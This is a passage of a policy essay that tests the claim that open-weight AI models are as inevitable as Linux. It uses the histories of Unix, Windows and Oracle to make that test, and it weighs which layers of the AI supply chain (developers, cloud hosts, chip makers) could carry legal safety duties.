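# Is open AI infrastructure inevitable, and where can safety obligations be imposed?

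## The claim of inevitability and how to test it

Infrastructure software is software on which people build many other products, such as operating systems, databases and the programs that serve web pages. Some of it is open source, which means anyone may use, study, change and share it, and some is proprietary, which means one company owns the code and decides who may do what with it. Most web servers run Linux, an open-source operating system, while most office computers run Microsoft's proprietary Windows.

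Artificial intelligence has had a similar split since about 2023. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use these closed models over the internet. Other developers, including Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, have published weights that anyone can download. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't switch off that copy, see what it does or ban its user.

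This argument about business history therefore matters for safety law. A government can order the owner of a closed model to add safeguards or withdraw it. If open models take over, as some well-known people in the field expect, the same order would do much less, and lawmakers would have to act before release or place the duty on someone else.

### The claim and its weaker relatives

Yann LeCun makes the claim most bluntly. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. On 23 June 2026 he gave the keynote at a day on open-source AI at UN Headquarters in New York, which Richardson (2026) describes in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. LeCun said that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell or Hewlett-Packard and run proprietary operating systems on them,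 but that cheap standard hardware and open-source software then replaced these systems. (Dell fits this account poorly, since it sold a lot of the cheap standard hardware.) He said that mobile network software had made the same shift and that AI will too, because buyers want something cheaper, more secure and easier to run on their own machines. "I think that is the direction of history. It's inevitable," he said. Those words appear in both the United Nations' automatic transcript and the edited one that Belshaw (2026) published in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

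Jim Zemlin, who runs the nonprofit Linux Foundation, had been just as sure sixteen months earlier. "Open wins in technologies that drive a shared benefit. Always," he wrote in *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025). His evidence was the speed of copying. A day after OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, released an open version. Zemlin concluded that the closed companies' head start had shrunk to 24 hours, though he conceded that the copy was "not yet comparable".

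Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, compared open AI models to Linux in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". AFP, in *What you need to know about Meta's open-source AI* (2024), called him an unexpected evangelist for open-source AI. According to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), he argued that open models would overtake closed ones just as Linux had overtaken many closed versions of Unix, an older family of operating systems. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*).

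LeCun and Zemlin's claim, taken literally, is very strong: all infrastructure software eventually becomes open, so AI models, being infrastructure, will too. Many supporters of open models make a weaker claim. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) recalls watching Linux displace Sun's Solaris and suspects that "something similar" will happen, though he admits a bias toward open source. He argues that open models only have to be good enough for most jobs, and that closed models can stay ahead on the hardest. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, interprets current trends as pointing toward openness. This forecast is based on this year's numbers and could change with new data next year.

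LeCun also holds that openness should win, a recommendation that doesn't depend on openness being inevitable. In the same speech, he warned that a handful of proprietary systems might end up filtering everybody's information, and he asked governments to back Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in many countries to train one open model together. He can consistently want to speed up something he thinks is inevitable, but his warning only makes sense if a closed future is a real possibility.

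Twenty-five organisations signed NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering a ban on open weights. The letter opens with the same history as LeCun's speech, in which pioneers shared their code in the 1980s and the resulting software came to support most of the internet. It says that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI and that "A strong AI ecosystem is not a foregone conclusion." The signatories ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They include Zemlin's Linux Foundation, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, none of which would have needed to sign such a letter if openness always won.

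### What "open" means when the product is a model

Part of the trouble is that people use "open" for several arrangements. Open source, in the strict sense, gives everyone four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share) and supplies whatever is needed to exercise them. For ordinary software, that is the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A source-available licence lets people read the code and use it for some purposes but forbids others, most often selling it as a rival service. Open core is a business model in which the base of the product is open and the company charges for proprietary parts or services on top.

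*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) lists the parts of a model as the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and running the training. A closed developer releases none of these, while an open-weight developer releases the weights. The Initiative defines open source AI as requiring the weights and the code, plus either the data or a detailed account of how the developer put the data together. Only a few models meet that standard. One is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Because its data and intermediate versions are public, researchers could add new facts to the training data and observe whether the model memorised or forgot them. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe.

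Meta called its Llama models open source, but Nobel and colleagues point out that the Llama 3.2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed prohibited uses. The standard definition of open source allows neither restriction. In older terminology, Llama was closer to source-available.

Nobel and colleagues' more important point is that no change of licence would turn weights into source code. Open-source software developed through pull requests and forks. In a pull request, an outsider sends an improvement back for the maintainers to merge. Intel and AMD do this for the parts of Linux that run their chips, which benefits every other Linux user. In a fork, somebody copies the whole project and takes it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of macOS from other people's open code. With weights alone, they argue, neither works properly. Contributors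 can't predict how changing a few weights will affect the rest of the model. Outsiders also can't retrain the model from scratch, because the weights don't preserve enough of the training data to recover it, so even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

This is mostly right but a little too strong, because outsiders can develop an open-weight model further, sometimes a long way. Nobel and colleagues themselves mention "badLlama", a version with all the safeguards stripped out. And by early 2025, as Zemlin notes, DeepSeek had improved the reasoning of Llama models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. But outsiders can't easily pool their improvements in one shared model that keeps getting better. Such pooling is a large part of how Linux grew, so the analogy with Linux is weakest where the people who use it rely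 on it most.

### The layers underneath and on top

A model is also only one layer of a supply chain that consists of chips, cloud hosts, weights and applications. Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. The chatbot is the application, and the bank is the deployer, the company that puts a model into a product. The bank may have downloaded the weights from a model repository such as Hugging Face, and may run them on computers rented from a cloud host such as Amazon. Those computers contain chips that Nvidia probably designed. Sometimes a different company handles each layer, but one company can handle all four. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications.

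Nobel and colleagues divide the chain more finely, into eight components that include system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), operating records and the people who do the work. They argue that each component can be more or less open independently of the rest, and that asking whether "AI" is open or closed hides most of the choices. Sergio Gago, the chief technology officer of the data company Cloudera, made a related complaint on the same United Nations stage as LeCun, saying that an open model that runs on proprietary data formats and cloud interfaces is still a locked system.

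### Why a company gives software away

The economics give reason to expect a mix of open and closed layers. Two products are complements when a lower price for one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern credits the programmer Joel Spolsky with observing in 2002 that technology companies try to dominate one layer while encouraging so much competition in neighbouring layers that prices there collapse. Giving software away is a good way to collapse its price, so a chip maker has good reason to favour free models, which increase demand for its chips.

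Put as a condition, a company gains by opening a product when

*extra profit on complements + value of outside contributions > profit given up on the product itself.*

The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and serve only to show how the condition behaves.

| Invented company | Extra profit on complements | Outside contributions | Profit given up | Net gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
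| Chip maker opening ordinary software | 200 | 70 | 240 | +30 |
| Same chip maker opening model weights | 200 | 10 | 240 | −30 |
| Lab that sells only its model | 30 | 10 | 240 | −200 |
| Same lab after a rival publishes an equally good model | 30 | 10 | 25 | +15 |

The chip maker opens its ordinary software but keeps its weights closed, and the only difference is how much useful work comes back from outside, which is the pull-request problem in financial terms. The last two rows contain what is probably the best argument for inevitability. The lab doesn't want to publish anything, but once a rival publishes something as good, the lab's customers can leave. It then has little profit left to protect, and opening becomes profitable. One release can set off another in this way. The chain stops wherever a company stays far enough ahead that buyers don't see the free model as a substitute, and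 a lab that keeps bringing out better models may stay ahead for a long time.

A company also makes this calculation again for each version, so it can publish one model and keep the next private, as the change in Zuckerberg's tone suggests. The calculation leaves out harm to strangers, so a release can be profitable even if it does more harm to others than the company gains. This is the usual economic argument for having a law.

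Matt Asay, a columnist who has written about open source for years, offers a rival account of the history that fits this arithmetic well. In InfoWorld's *How much will openness matter to AI?* he calls the idea that openness is a force of nature comforting but "mostly wrong". He argues that open source wins once a layer becomes something that every company needs and "no one wants to compete on". Google, Facebook and Amazon all needed an operating system for their servers, but none of them would have won a customer by having a better one. So they shared the work on Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services. In the table's terms, the profit they gave up was close to zero.

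Asay expects AI to divide along the same line, with open models as a base and the money going to proprietary guardrails, specialised agents and private data. Zemlin also thinks that value will move up the stack, but they disagree about whether this has to happen. Asay thinks it depends on companies losing interest in competing over the model itself, and in late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing mainly over models.

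### What would count against the claim

A single counterexample would refute the claim that infrastructure software always becomes open. It would have to be software that many products depend on and that has stayed proprietary for decades despite open alternatives. The obvious candidates are Windows, Oracle's database and CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips.

Defenders of the inevitability claim can respond to a technology that stayed closed by saying "not yet", or by deciding that it was never really infrastructure or, in Zemlin's version, didn't "drive a shared benefit". If the only way to tell that a technology meets these criteria is that it became open, the claim is true by definition and useless for forecasting. Asay's account runs the same risk, since one could decide after the fact that nobody had wanted to compete on whatever opened. It needs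 an independent sign that companies still have something to compete for, and a reasonable one is that customers pay noticeably more for the best proprietary version.

The most common mistake in testing the claim is to count only open-source successes. LeCun's examples are web servers, mobile towers and phones, but he qualified the last with "unless you have an iPhone", an exception that covers a very large and very profitable share of the market. A sample drawn from today's famous open-source projects will contain only layers that became open. A fair test starts with layers that mattered, whatever became of them, and then checks which ones opened. Even then, a handful of well-known cases can refute "always" and show what tends to go with openness, but can't be used to estimate whether infrastructure opens 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

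It also helps to define winning beforehand. According to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, open models handle 20% of usage, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but collect 4% of the revenue, so how far they have won depends on which measure is used. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, suggests a third measure, which is who gained freedom. By his account, open source set out to free computer users and freed developers instead. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* raises another doubt about what counts as winning, because it argues that Apache, the open-source web server, was never competing with Netscape and Microsoft over whose source code was easier to get.

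For safety, the relevant question is whether and how soon a dangerous capability becomes downloadable, which none of these measures quite captures. Lorica estimates that open-weight models take around four months to match closed ones. If that holds for dangerous capabilities too, lawmakers would face copies that nobody can recall, even if the strong claim is false and closed companies keep nearly all the revenue for good.

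### Four questions for a safety duty

Safety leverage here means the power to reduce harm by placing a legal duty at one layer of the chain. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied a similar problem when he asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor profit from but could prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He called them gatekeepers because they can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An auditor, for example, can keep a fraudulent company from selling its shares by refusing to sign its accounts. A cloud host or chip maker is in much the same position toward someone who misuses a model. A developer fits less neatly because it is partly a gatekeeper and partly the maker of the model that does the damage.

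Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, reduces Kraakman's conditions to three. The gatekeeper must be able to detect or stop the misconduct, must do so more cheaply than the police or a regulator, and should already have its own reason to try, such as a reputation to protect. Adapted to AI, this line of work suggests four questions to ask about any proposed duty.

**Is there an identifiable party within legal reach?** Kraakman could largely assume there was, since auditors have offices and licences that can be revoked. But an AI developer on another continent may ignore a court order, and someone who anonymously uploads a modified model may be impossible to find.

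**Can that party see the harm or stop it?** The operator of a closed model can read what users type and close their accounts, but a developer who has published weights can do neither. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200. Before publishing the weights, however, the same developer could test the model thoroughly. Seeing harm and stopping it are also separate abilities, and Huang distinguishes gatekeepers who must block wrongdoing, like auditors, from those who must report it, like banks.

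**Can users go around it?** Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that the success of gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily they can take their business elsewhere. If one cloud host is strict and fifty are lax, the strict one mostly inconveniences its own customers. If there are only three hosts and all three have the duty, it may be much harder to avoid, unless the model is small enough to run on a home computer.

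**How much would the duty harm lawful users?** Gatekeepers who fear liability turn away doubtful customers along with guilty ones. Huang's example is banking, where rules against money laundering led some banks to pull out of Caribbean countries, leaving people there with fewer places to keep their money. Banks may also compete to look strict, each hoping to push launderers toward the others, until all of them spend more on checks than the checks are worth. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such a duty is justified only if, together with the ordinary liability of the wrongdoers and their companies, it deters misconduct at a lower cost than the alternatives would, and that this is very hard to show. For AI, justifying a duty on cloud hosts, for example, would take more than showing that it stops some misuse. It would also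 require comparing that duty with one on the developer or the deployer, including how much each would harm lawful users.

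## Linux: infrastructure that became open

Linux is the best example for people who expect AI models to become open. In the mid-1990s, a bank or telephone company that needed a powerful, reliable server usually bought one running a proprietary version of Unix. Today the same company would probably run Linux, which is free to copy and which no single company owns.

### How Linux replaced Unix

Unix came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In the 1970s AT&T let universities and other sites have it for little or nothing, and programmers at those sites improved it and shared their changes. In the early 1980s AT&T began enforcing its rights over the code, while computer makers licensed Unix and sold their own versions. According to digitalforensics.ch, these companies added proprietary features to win customers, which made the versions incompatible.

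The manufacturers tried to fix this. AT&T and Sun set out to combine the best versions into one, but other licensees feared that Sun would gain an advantage and in 1988 formed a group to promote an "open" Unix. AT&T and its allies then formed a rival group. As Bell Labs' *The UNIX wars* (2002) recounts, each group released its own version, adding two more. When IBM, Intel and the Unix vendor SCO announced one last merger of Unix versions in 1998, developers and the trade press were mostly amused, according to the history of Unix on Linuxtopia.

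By then Linux was an alternative. Linus Torvalds, a 21-year-old student, had started it in 1991 as a Unix-like system for ordinary personal computers. His first licence barred anyone from charging for it, but he soon switched to the GNU General Public License (GPL) after hearing its inventor, Richard Stallman, speak, according to P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*. The GPL lets anyone change and sell the software, but whoever distributes a changed version must supply its source code on the same terms. IBM could therefore improve Linux without worrying that Hewlett-Packard would turn its work into a better, proprietary version, which is roughly what had happened to Unix.

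The GPL's importance to Linux is easy to overstate. Companies that only run a modified Linux on their own servers don't distribute it, so they can keep their changes private. The Apache web server came to dominate its market under a licence that lets anyone make a proprietary version. BSD, a free Unix from Berkeley with a similarly permissive licence, fell behind Linux, but people still dispute why. Some blame a lawsuit by AT&T, but FOSSlife doubts that a two-year interruption could do so much damage and puts more weight on BSD's repeated splits into rival projects.

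Cheap hardware mattered at least as much. Linux ran on standard Intel machines, which cost far less than Sun's. In the third quarter of 2002, the market for Linux servers grew 26.7 per cent from a year earlier and the market for Windows servers grew 3.2 per cent, while Unix servers lost share, according to IDC figures in RCPmag's *IDC* (2002). But Windows servers still outsold Linux servers several times over. Cheap hardware helped a proprietary system too, a point LeCun left out when he told the story at the United Nations.

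IBM made Linux commercially respectable. In a December 2000 speech, its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, promised to spend $1 billion on Linux the following year and said that 1,500 IBM developers were already working on it. *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001* (Wilcox, 2000) also quoted a Gartner analyst who saw nobody making "major commitments" to Linux for commercial applications yet. IBM didn't plan to sell Linux itself, and the head of its Linux centre told Computerworld that it had no interest in having its own distribution (a packaged version of the system). Instead, it sold machines, business software and consulting. The week before Gerstner's speech, IBM had replaced 70 Sun servers at the Scandinavian telephone company Telia with one of its mainframes.

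Web companies had a simpler reason, which was to avoid paying a licence fee for each of thousands of cheap servers. Google was using Linux servers by 1998, and Dell began installing Linux on some of its servers in 1999, according to Linux Journal's *Jean Staten Healy*. In the early 2000s, these cheap machines took over work that Sun's servers had done, and in 2009 Oracle agreed to buy Sun for about $7.4 billion.

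Gerstner had called the movement toward standards-based computing "inexorable" and said that Sun, EMC and Microsoft were running "the last big proprietary play we'll see in this industry" for a long time. He was right about Sun, but 26 years later Microsoft still sells Windows and Linux runs on only a small share of desktop computers.

### How much runs on Linux

Linux's share depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Usage of Linux as operating system broken down by content languages* (2026) put it at 62.5 per cent of websites whose operating system is known, as of 10 September 2026. This figure counts websites, and one machine can host thousands of them. It also excludes company servers that outsiders can't see, which can change the result a lot. A 1996 survey that included servers behind corporate firewalls found open-source web software on only 7 per cent of them, far below what surveys of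 public sites suggested.

In public clouds the share is higher. W3Techs' *Usage of Linux as operating system broken down by data center providers* (2025) found Linux on 82.7 per cent of the websites hosted at Amazon and 98.3 per cent of those at Google, again counting only sites whose operating system is known. Microsoft, whose chief executive called Linux a cancer in 2001, measures its Azure cloud in processor cores, which are closer than website counts to how much computing customers buy. More than two-thirds of those cores run Linux, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pushes Further Into Linux with Azure Linux 4.0 Rollout* (2026).

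Linux's dominance is most complete on supercomputers. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 most powerful machines twice a year. Linux Magazine's *Top 500* reported that 426 of them ran Linux in November 2007, while 30 ran Unix and 6 ran Windows. By 2017 all 500 ran Linux, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers*, and Command Linux (2026) reports the same for the November 2025 list. But these are unusual machines with expert staff, so the list is a poor guide to what ordinary companies use.

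### Why people worked on something they couldn't sell

Economists were at first puzzled that thousands of good programmers would give their work away, often to very rich companies. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that programmers contribute when the benefits, now and later, outweigh the time they spend. The immediate benefit is often a fix for their own problem. The founders of Apache, for instance, were mostly administrators struggling with the same faulty web server. The later benefit is reputation. Anyone can read open code and see who wrote it and how hard the task was, so good work can lead to a job or funding for a start-up. This also helps explain Linux's weakness on the desktop, because programmers gain less standing among their peers by making menus easy for beginners.

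According to Lerner and Tirole, companies release code to profit from complements, as described in the previous section. They add that the temptation is greatest for a company too small to compete in the product's own market or falling behind there. They also expected companies to spend too little on shared code unless they formed a consortium, since each would rather let the others pay. Companies did eventually form one, the Linux Foundation, which now has more than 1,000 member organisations. P3 Institute describes such foundations as referees for projects in which competitors work together.

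This worked only because the job could be divided. Lerner and Tirole argue that a successful project needs modules, parts that people can work on separately with little contact. Their best evidence is Netscape's web browser. Netscape published much of the browser's code in 1998, but outside developers sent in only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Netscape's proposed licence and its unwillingness to release more of the code put some people off, but the main problem seems to have been that the program's parts were too entangled for an outsider to change one safely, and Netscape had to restructure it.

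An open-source project can also do well with a fairly small core of contributors. In a study of 3,149 projects that Lerner and Tirole cite, more than three-quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors made a single contribution, and the top tenth wrote 72 per cent of the code. But outsiders have to be able to join the core, and each piece of work has to be useful before all the others are finished.

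Linux also met Matt Asay's two conditions, since many companies needed a server operating system and few made their profits by selling one. Once someone had written a piece of Linux, anyone could copy it for free.

### Who made the money

Companies that sold Linux did reasonably well, after a stock bubble. In December 1999 the stock market valued Red Hat, which sold packaged Linux and support, at $17 billion and VA Linux, which sold computers built to run it, at $10 billion. Both valuations then fell a long way, but Red Hat recovered, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019.

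Companies that built services on free software made far more. Amazon's cloud business had operating income of about $12.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to a P3 Institute publication whose author was for many years a partner at Benchmark, an early investor in Red Hat. At that rate, it earns Red Hat's sale price in a little over eight months. Linux is only one reason for this profit, and Amazon also had to build the data centres, but it never had to pay an operating-system vendor that could raise its prices.

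The blogger peteridah, who trained as a Sun administrator and later worked at Red Hat, concludes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that openness at one layer moved the concentration of power elsewhere. If that happens with AI, free models could leave a few large cloud hosts with a lot of power. That might help safety law, because a large cloud host is much easier to find than someone who has downloaded a model.

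### Does model training work the same way?

Many companies need an AI model, so that condition holds. The condition about profits holds for Nvidia or a bank with a chatbot, but not for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main product is the model. But Sun was in much the same position with its servers and Solaris, and it couldn't keep Unix proprietary because others could together build a good enough substitute. So the analogy depends mostly on whether outsiders can build a good enough substitute for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

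In 2002, Lerner and Tirole doubted that the open-source method could spread to other industries. Their example was biotechnology, where a project may not split into small independent tasks, few users can adapt a molecule to their own needs, and testing a drug is very expensive. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is more like drug development than like Linux. Linux contributors could use computers they already owned, but training a modern model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders also can't send back improvements to a model for its maintainers to merge, as they do with Linux.

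Linux needed big money too, but IBM's billion dollars paid for many separate pieces of work, each useful as soon as it was finished. Other companies could add to them even if IBM stopped paying. Improvements to an AI model don't build up in this way. Much of the knowledge carries over, but someone has to pay for the next large training run and then decide again whether to publish the result.

In practice, that someone has been a rich company. Tan and colleagues noted in 2025 that well-funded private companies had pretrained all of the strongest and most-used open models. In late May of that year, one of Meta's smaller Llama models was getting about 6 million downloads a month, while a similar-sized Olmo model from the nonprofit Ai2 was getting about 29,000. These figures are old for this field, and downloads measure popularity better than quality, but they illustrate a dependence that Linux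 users didn't have. Tan and colleagues warn that Meta can stop publishing models at any time.

Cheap copying is the condition that carries over best from Linux to AI, since a copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. Small models run on a laptop, but large ones need expensive chips for every answer, so most people who want to use a large open model have to rent access to it. This hardware requirement mainly affects who earns the money, and it weakens the analogy less than the training problem does. Linux needs a computer too, and several hosts can compete to run the same weights, which keeps the price down.

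### Could the collaboration happen somewhere else?

Supporters of open models reasonably reply that people can collaborate without editing the same weights. Many fine-tune a published model, training it further on their own data, for example in a language it handles badly. Others share the tools. O'Reilly quotes the engineer Addy Osmani as saying that almost nobody he works with touches the weights, but they constantly rewrite the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. A survey O'Reilly cites lists more than 24,600 open-source AI projects. He thinks a system's design matters as much as its licence. Programmers collaborated on Unix while AT&T still owned it, because it consisted of small parts that fitted together. OpenOffice was open but built as one block, and it never attracted much of a community.

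This is a good account of where outsiders can contribute, but it gives little support to the claim that models will become open. Fine-tuning produces thousands of separate models without improving the base model they share. The shared tools also work just as well with closed models. Anthropic created one of the most important, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting applications to tools and data. It transferred the protocol to a body within the Linux Foundation but did not release Claude's weights.

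LeCun's Project Tapestry is a more direct answer, because it tries to make training itself collaborative. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in April 2026. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and machines, and sends only the resulting weights to be combined with everyone else's. The partners then continue training from the combined model. If this works at scale, it would be the closest thing yet to a pull request for weights, although maintainers can't review weights line by line as they can code.

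AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the project's first results. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. When one site dropped off, the others kept working. But halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging is awkward for partners on different continents because they have to send large files back and forth. Unequal hardware also caused trouble. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.

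The AI Alliance published these problems along with the successes, and they may well be solvable. The next round of tests, from September to November, was meant to move from two sites per run to many. These are early experiments, far from the frontier, and pooling computers doesn't reduce the total cost. The base-model group planned to start by selecting or adopting a model someone else had already published. The roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort in "Summer 2027+", if the partners can find enough computing power, data and money.

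In an AI Alliance announcement that same month, LeCun described Tapestry more carefully than in his speech at the United Nations, calling it "a test of whether frontier AI can be built as open infrastructure".

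## Windows, Oracle Database and CUDA: infrastructure that stayed proprietary

Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for his own desktop PC, but 35 years later it has done worst on desktops. Anyone can install it there for free, just as on a server, but most people keep Windows. Price and openness alone therefore can't explain Linux's success on servers.

### Windows and its applications

Windows is infrastructure in the ordinary sense, because companies have spent decades building accounting, design and medical software on it. Windows 11 alone runs on 1.6 billion PCs, according to Microsoft figures in Windows Latest (2026). Microsoft has led the PC operating system market since the early 1990s.

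In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Windows had more than 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, and well over 80 per cent if Apple's computers were included, according to his April 2000 ruling in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*. He attributed this to an "applications barrier to entry". People choose the system that runs the programs they need, and programmers write for the system that most people have. The judge counted about 70,000 Windows programs and thought that no newcomer could afford to match them, a claim that the Cato Institute disputed at the time. No customer needs all 70,000, but different customers need different ones. A dentist, for example, may stay with Windows because of a single program that controls the X-ray machine.

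In the findings Roole collected, the judge concluded that Linux, the obvious counterexample, didn't refute the barrier, even though thousands of volunteers were improving it for free. Most Linux users ran it on servers, and few software companies had followed the first ones in writing for it.

That was in 1999, and the desktop figures have moved only a little since. Langner (2026), in *LinuxPULSE*, puts Linux at 3.7 to 6.7 per cent of desktop use, averaged over September to November 2026, depending on which of three sources is used. One of them, StatCounter, reported 8.76 per cent in August and 6.12 per cent in November. It counts page views, so automated programs running on Linux can raise the figure without anybody replacing Windows. Windows Latest, which admittedly has a Windows readership, found that Linux made up about 16 per cent of Cloudflare's North American desktop traffic with bots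 included and 4.7 per cent without them. Windows had about 65 per cent of the human traffic and Apple's macOS about 28 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the judge's, but they suggest that Windows has lost more ground to macOS, which is also proprietary, than to Linux.

PC gaming is the most interesting exception. Windows ran on about 96 per cent of the computers on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, in 2011, 2016 and 2021, according to Ars Technica's *The RAMpocalypse has bought Microsoft valuable time in the fight against SteamOS* (2026). By November 2026 its share was 93.57 per cent, while Linux's had risen from 1.16 to 4.18 per cent in five years, according to GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026). Valve, which owns Steam, had paid for Proton, software that lets many Windows games run on Linux unchanged. Linux's growth after Proton lowered the applications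 barrier fits the judge's theory, although its share is still small.

### When can a paid system survive a free one?

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) uses a mathematical model to test whether a free system that improves faster must eventually drive out a paid one. New buyers arrive in each period and either pay for Windows or download Linux. They compare what each system is worth today, minus its price, and ignore the future. Producing another copy costs nothing. Each system becomes more valuable as its own installed base grows and less valuable as its rival's grows, because users report faults and attract people who write applications. Existing users leave at a constant rate.

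The model favours Linux in one respect, which is that an extra Linux user does more for Linux than an extra Windows user does for Windows. A number *s*, greater than 1, measures this advantage. What matters is then a weighted lead:

*lead = Windows' installed base − s × Linux's installed base*

Windows and Linux are equally good when Windows has a certain break-even lead, and below that lead nobody will pay for Windows. Microsoft starts above that point and sets its prices to maximise profit over the whole future. Linux has no strategy and is always free.

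Suppose Microsoft gave Windows away and won every buyer in every period. Its installed base would still stop growing once as many users dropped out as arrived, which happens at 1 divided by the drop-out rate, counting each period's buyers as 1. So Windows can survive if

*break-even lead < 1 ÷ drop-out rate*

With an invented drop-out rate of 25 per cent a year, the user base can never exceed four years' worth of buyers. If Windows needs a lead of three years' worth to stay better than Linux, Microsoft can keep it in the market. At a drop-out rate of 50 per cent, the base can never exceed two years' worth, and Microsoft cannot keep Windows in the market at any price.

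This condition doesn't include *s* because Linux can improve only through the users it has, and Microsoft can cut its price far enough to keep most users away. Even if Linux's learning advantage grows without limit, Windows stays in the market and ahead of Linux. But this depends on Microsoft giving up some profit now to protect its position later. If Microsoft charged the most profitable price in each period, Linux would replace Windows.

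Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also looked at what could change the result. A steady group of buyers who would have chosen Windows but are committed to Linux can force Microsoft out if the group is large enough or Linux improves fast enough. Microsoft is also more likely to exit if developing Windows has a fixed cost. Piracy helps Windows because someone with an illegal copy adds to its installed base rather than Linux's. Buyers who think ahead may also help Windows if they expect it to remain better.

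In their data on server shipments in 45 countries in 2001, countries with more piracy had less Linux relative to Windows, though the relationship was statistically weak. In a smaller sample of 22 countries, Linux did better where government organisations promoted open source. This fits the point about committed buyers, but governments may also have promoted Linux where it was already popular.

The model describes desktops fairly well and servers rather badly, even though an earlier draft, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003), named servers as the market that motivated it. Windows survived on servers, but Linux now runs most public websites and most of Microsoft's own cloud. The exception for committed buyers probably explains much of the difference, since IBM and the web companies had their own reasons to back Linux on servers. No group of comparable size and wealth was committed to Linux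 on the desktop, where the price of Windows is hidden in the price of the PC and few buyers choose an operating system.

### Oracle Database and the cost of leaving

Oracle began selling its database in 1979. Companies use it for records they must not lose or get wrong, such as bank balances and airline bookings, and much business software depends on a database of this kind. Two open rivals have been around since the mid-1990s. PostgreSQL came out of research at Berkeley, and MySQL came from a small Swedish company.

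Leaving Oracle is hard even though all three systems use SQL, a standard language for querying databases, because each has its own dialect. Oracle's customers also write programs in PL/SQL that run inside the database, and an old bank may depend on a huge number of them, some written by people who retired years ago. To switch, a customer has to translate these programs, check that they still give the same answers, and move the data without stopping the business.

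Amazon's consumer business took years to leave Oracle, even though Amazon sells competing databases and has plenty of engineers who understand them. In October 2019 Amazon announced that it had switched off the last of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases, after more than 100 teams had moved 75 petabytes of data. It said its database costs had fallen by over 60 per cent. The migration excluded some applications from outside suppliers that were too closely tied to Oracle.

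A company with less to gain from leaving Oracle might reasonably stay. If it pays Oracle $2 million a year, could save 60 per cent of that by leaving, and would have to spend $6 million on the move, it would need five years to break even. A serious failure during the move could cost more than all the savings. A start-up with no old data faces none of these costs or risks and can begin with PostgreSQL.

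This difference between old and new systems explains why measures of Oracle's position vary so much. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, about 56 per cent had used PostgreSQL in the past year, 41 per cent MySQL and 11 per cent Oracle. The DB-Engines ranking, which is based on signals such as search interest and job advertisements, still put Oracle first that year, with MySQL second and PostgreSQL fourth. Gartner estimated that Oracle's share of database revenue fell from over a third in 2017 to about a fifth in 2021. But much of the share it lost went to Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell proprietary databases as well as hosted versions of open ones.

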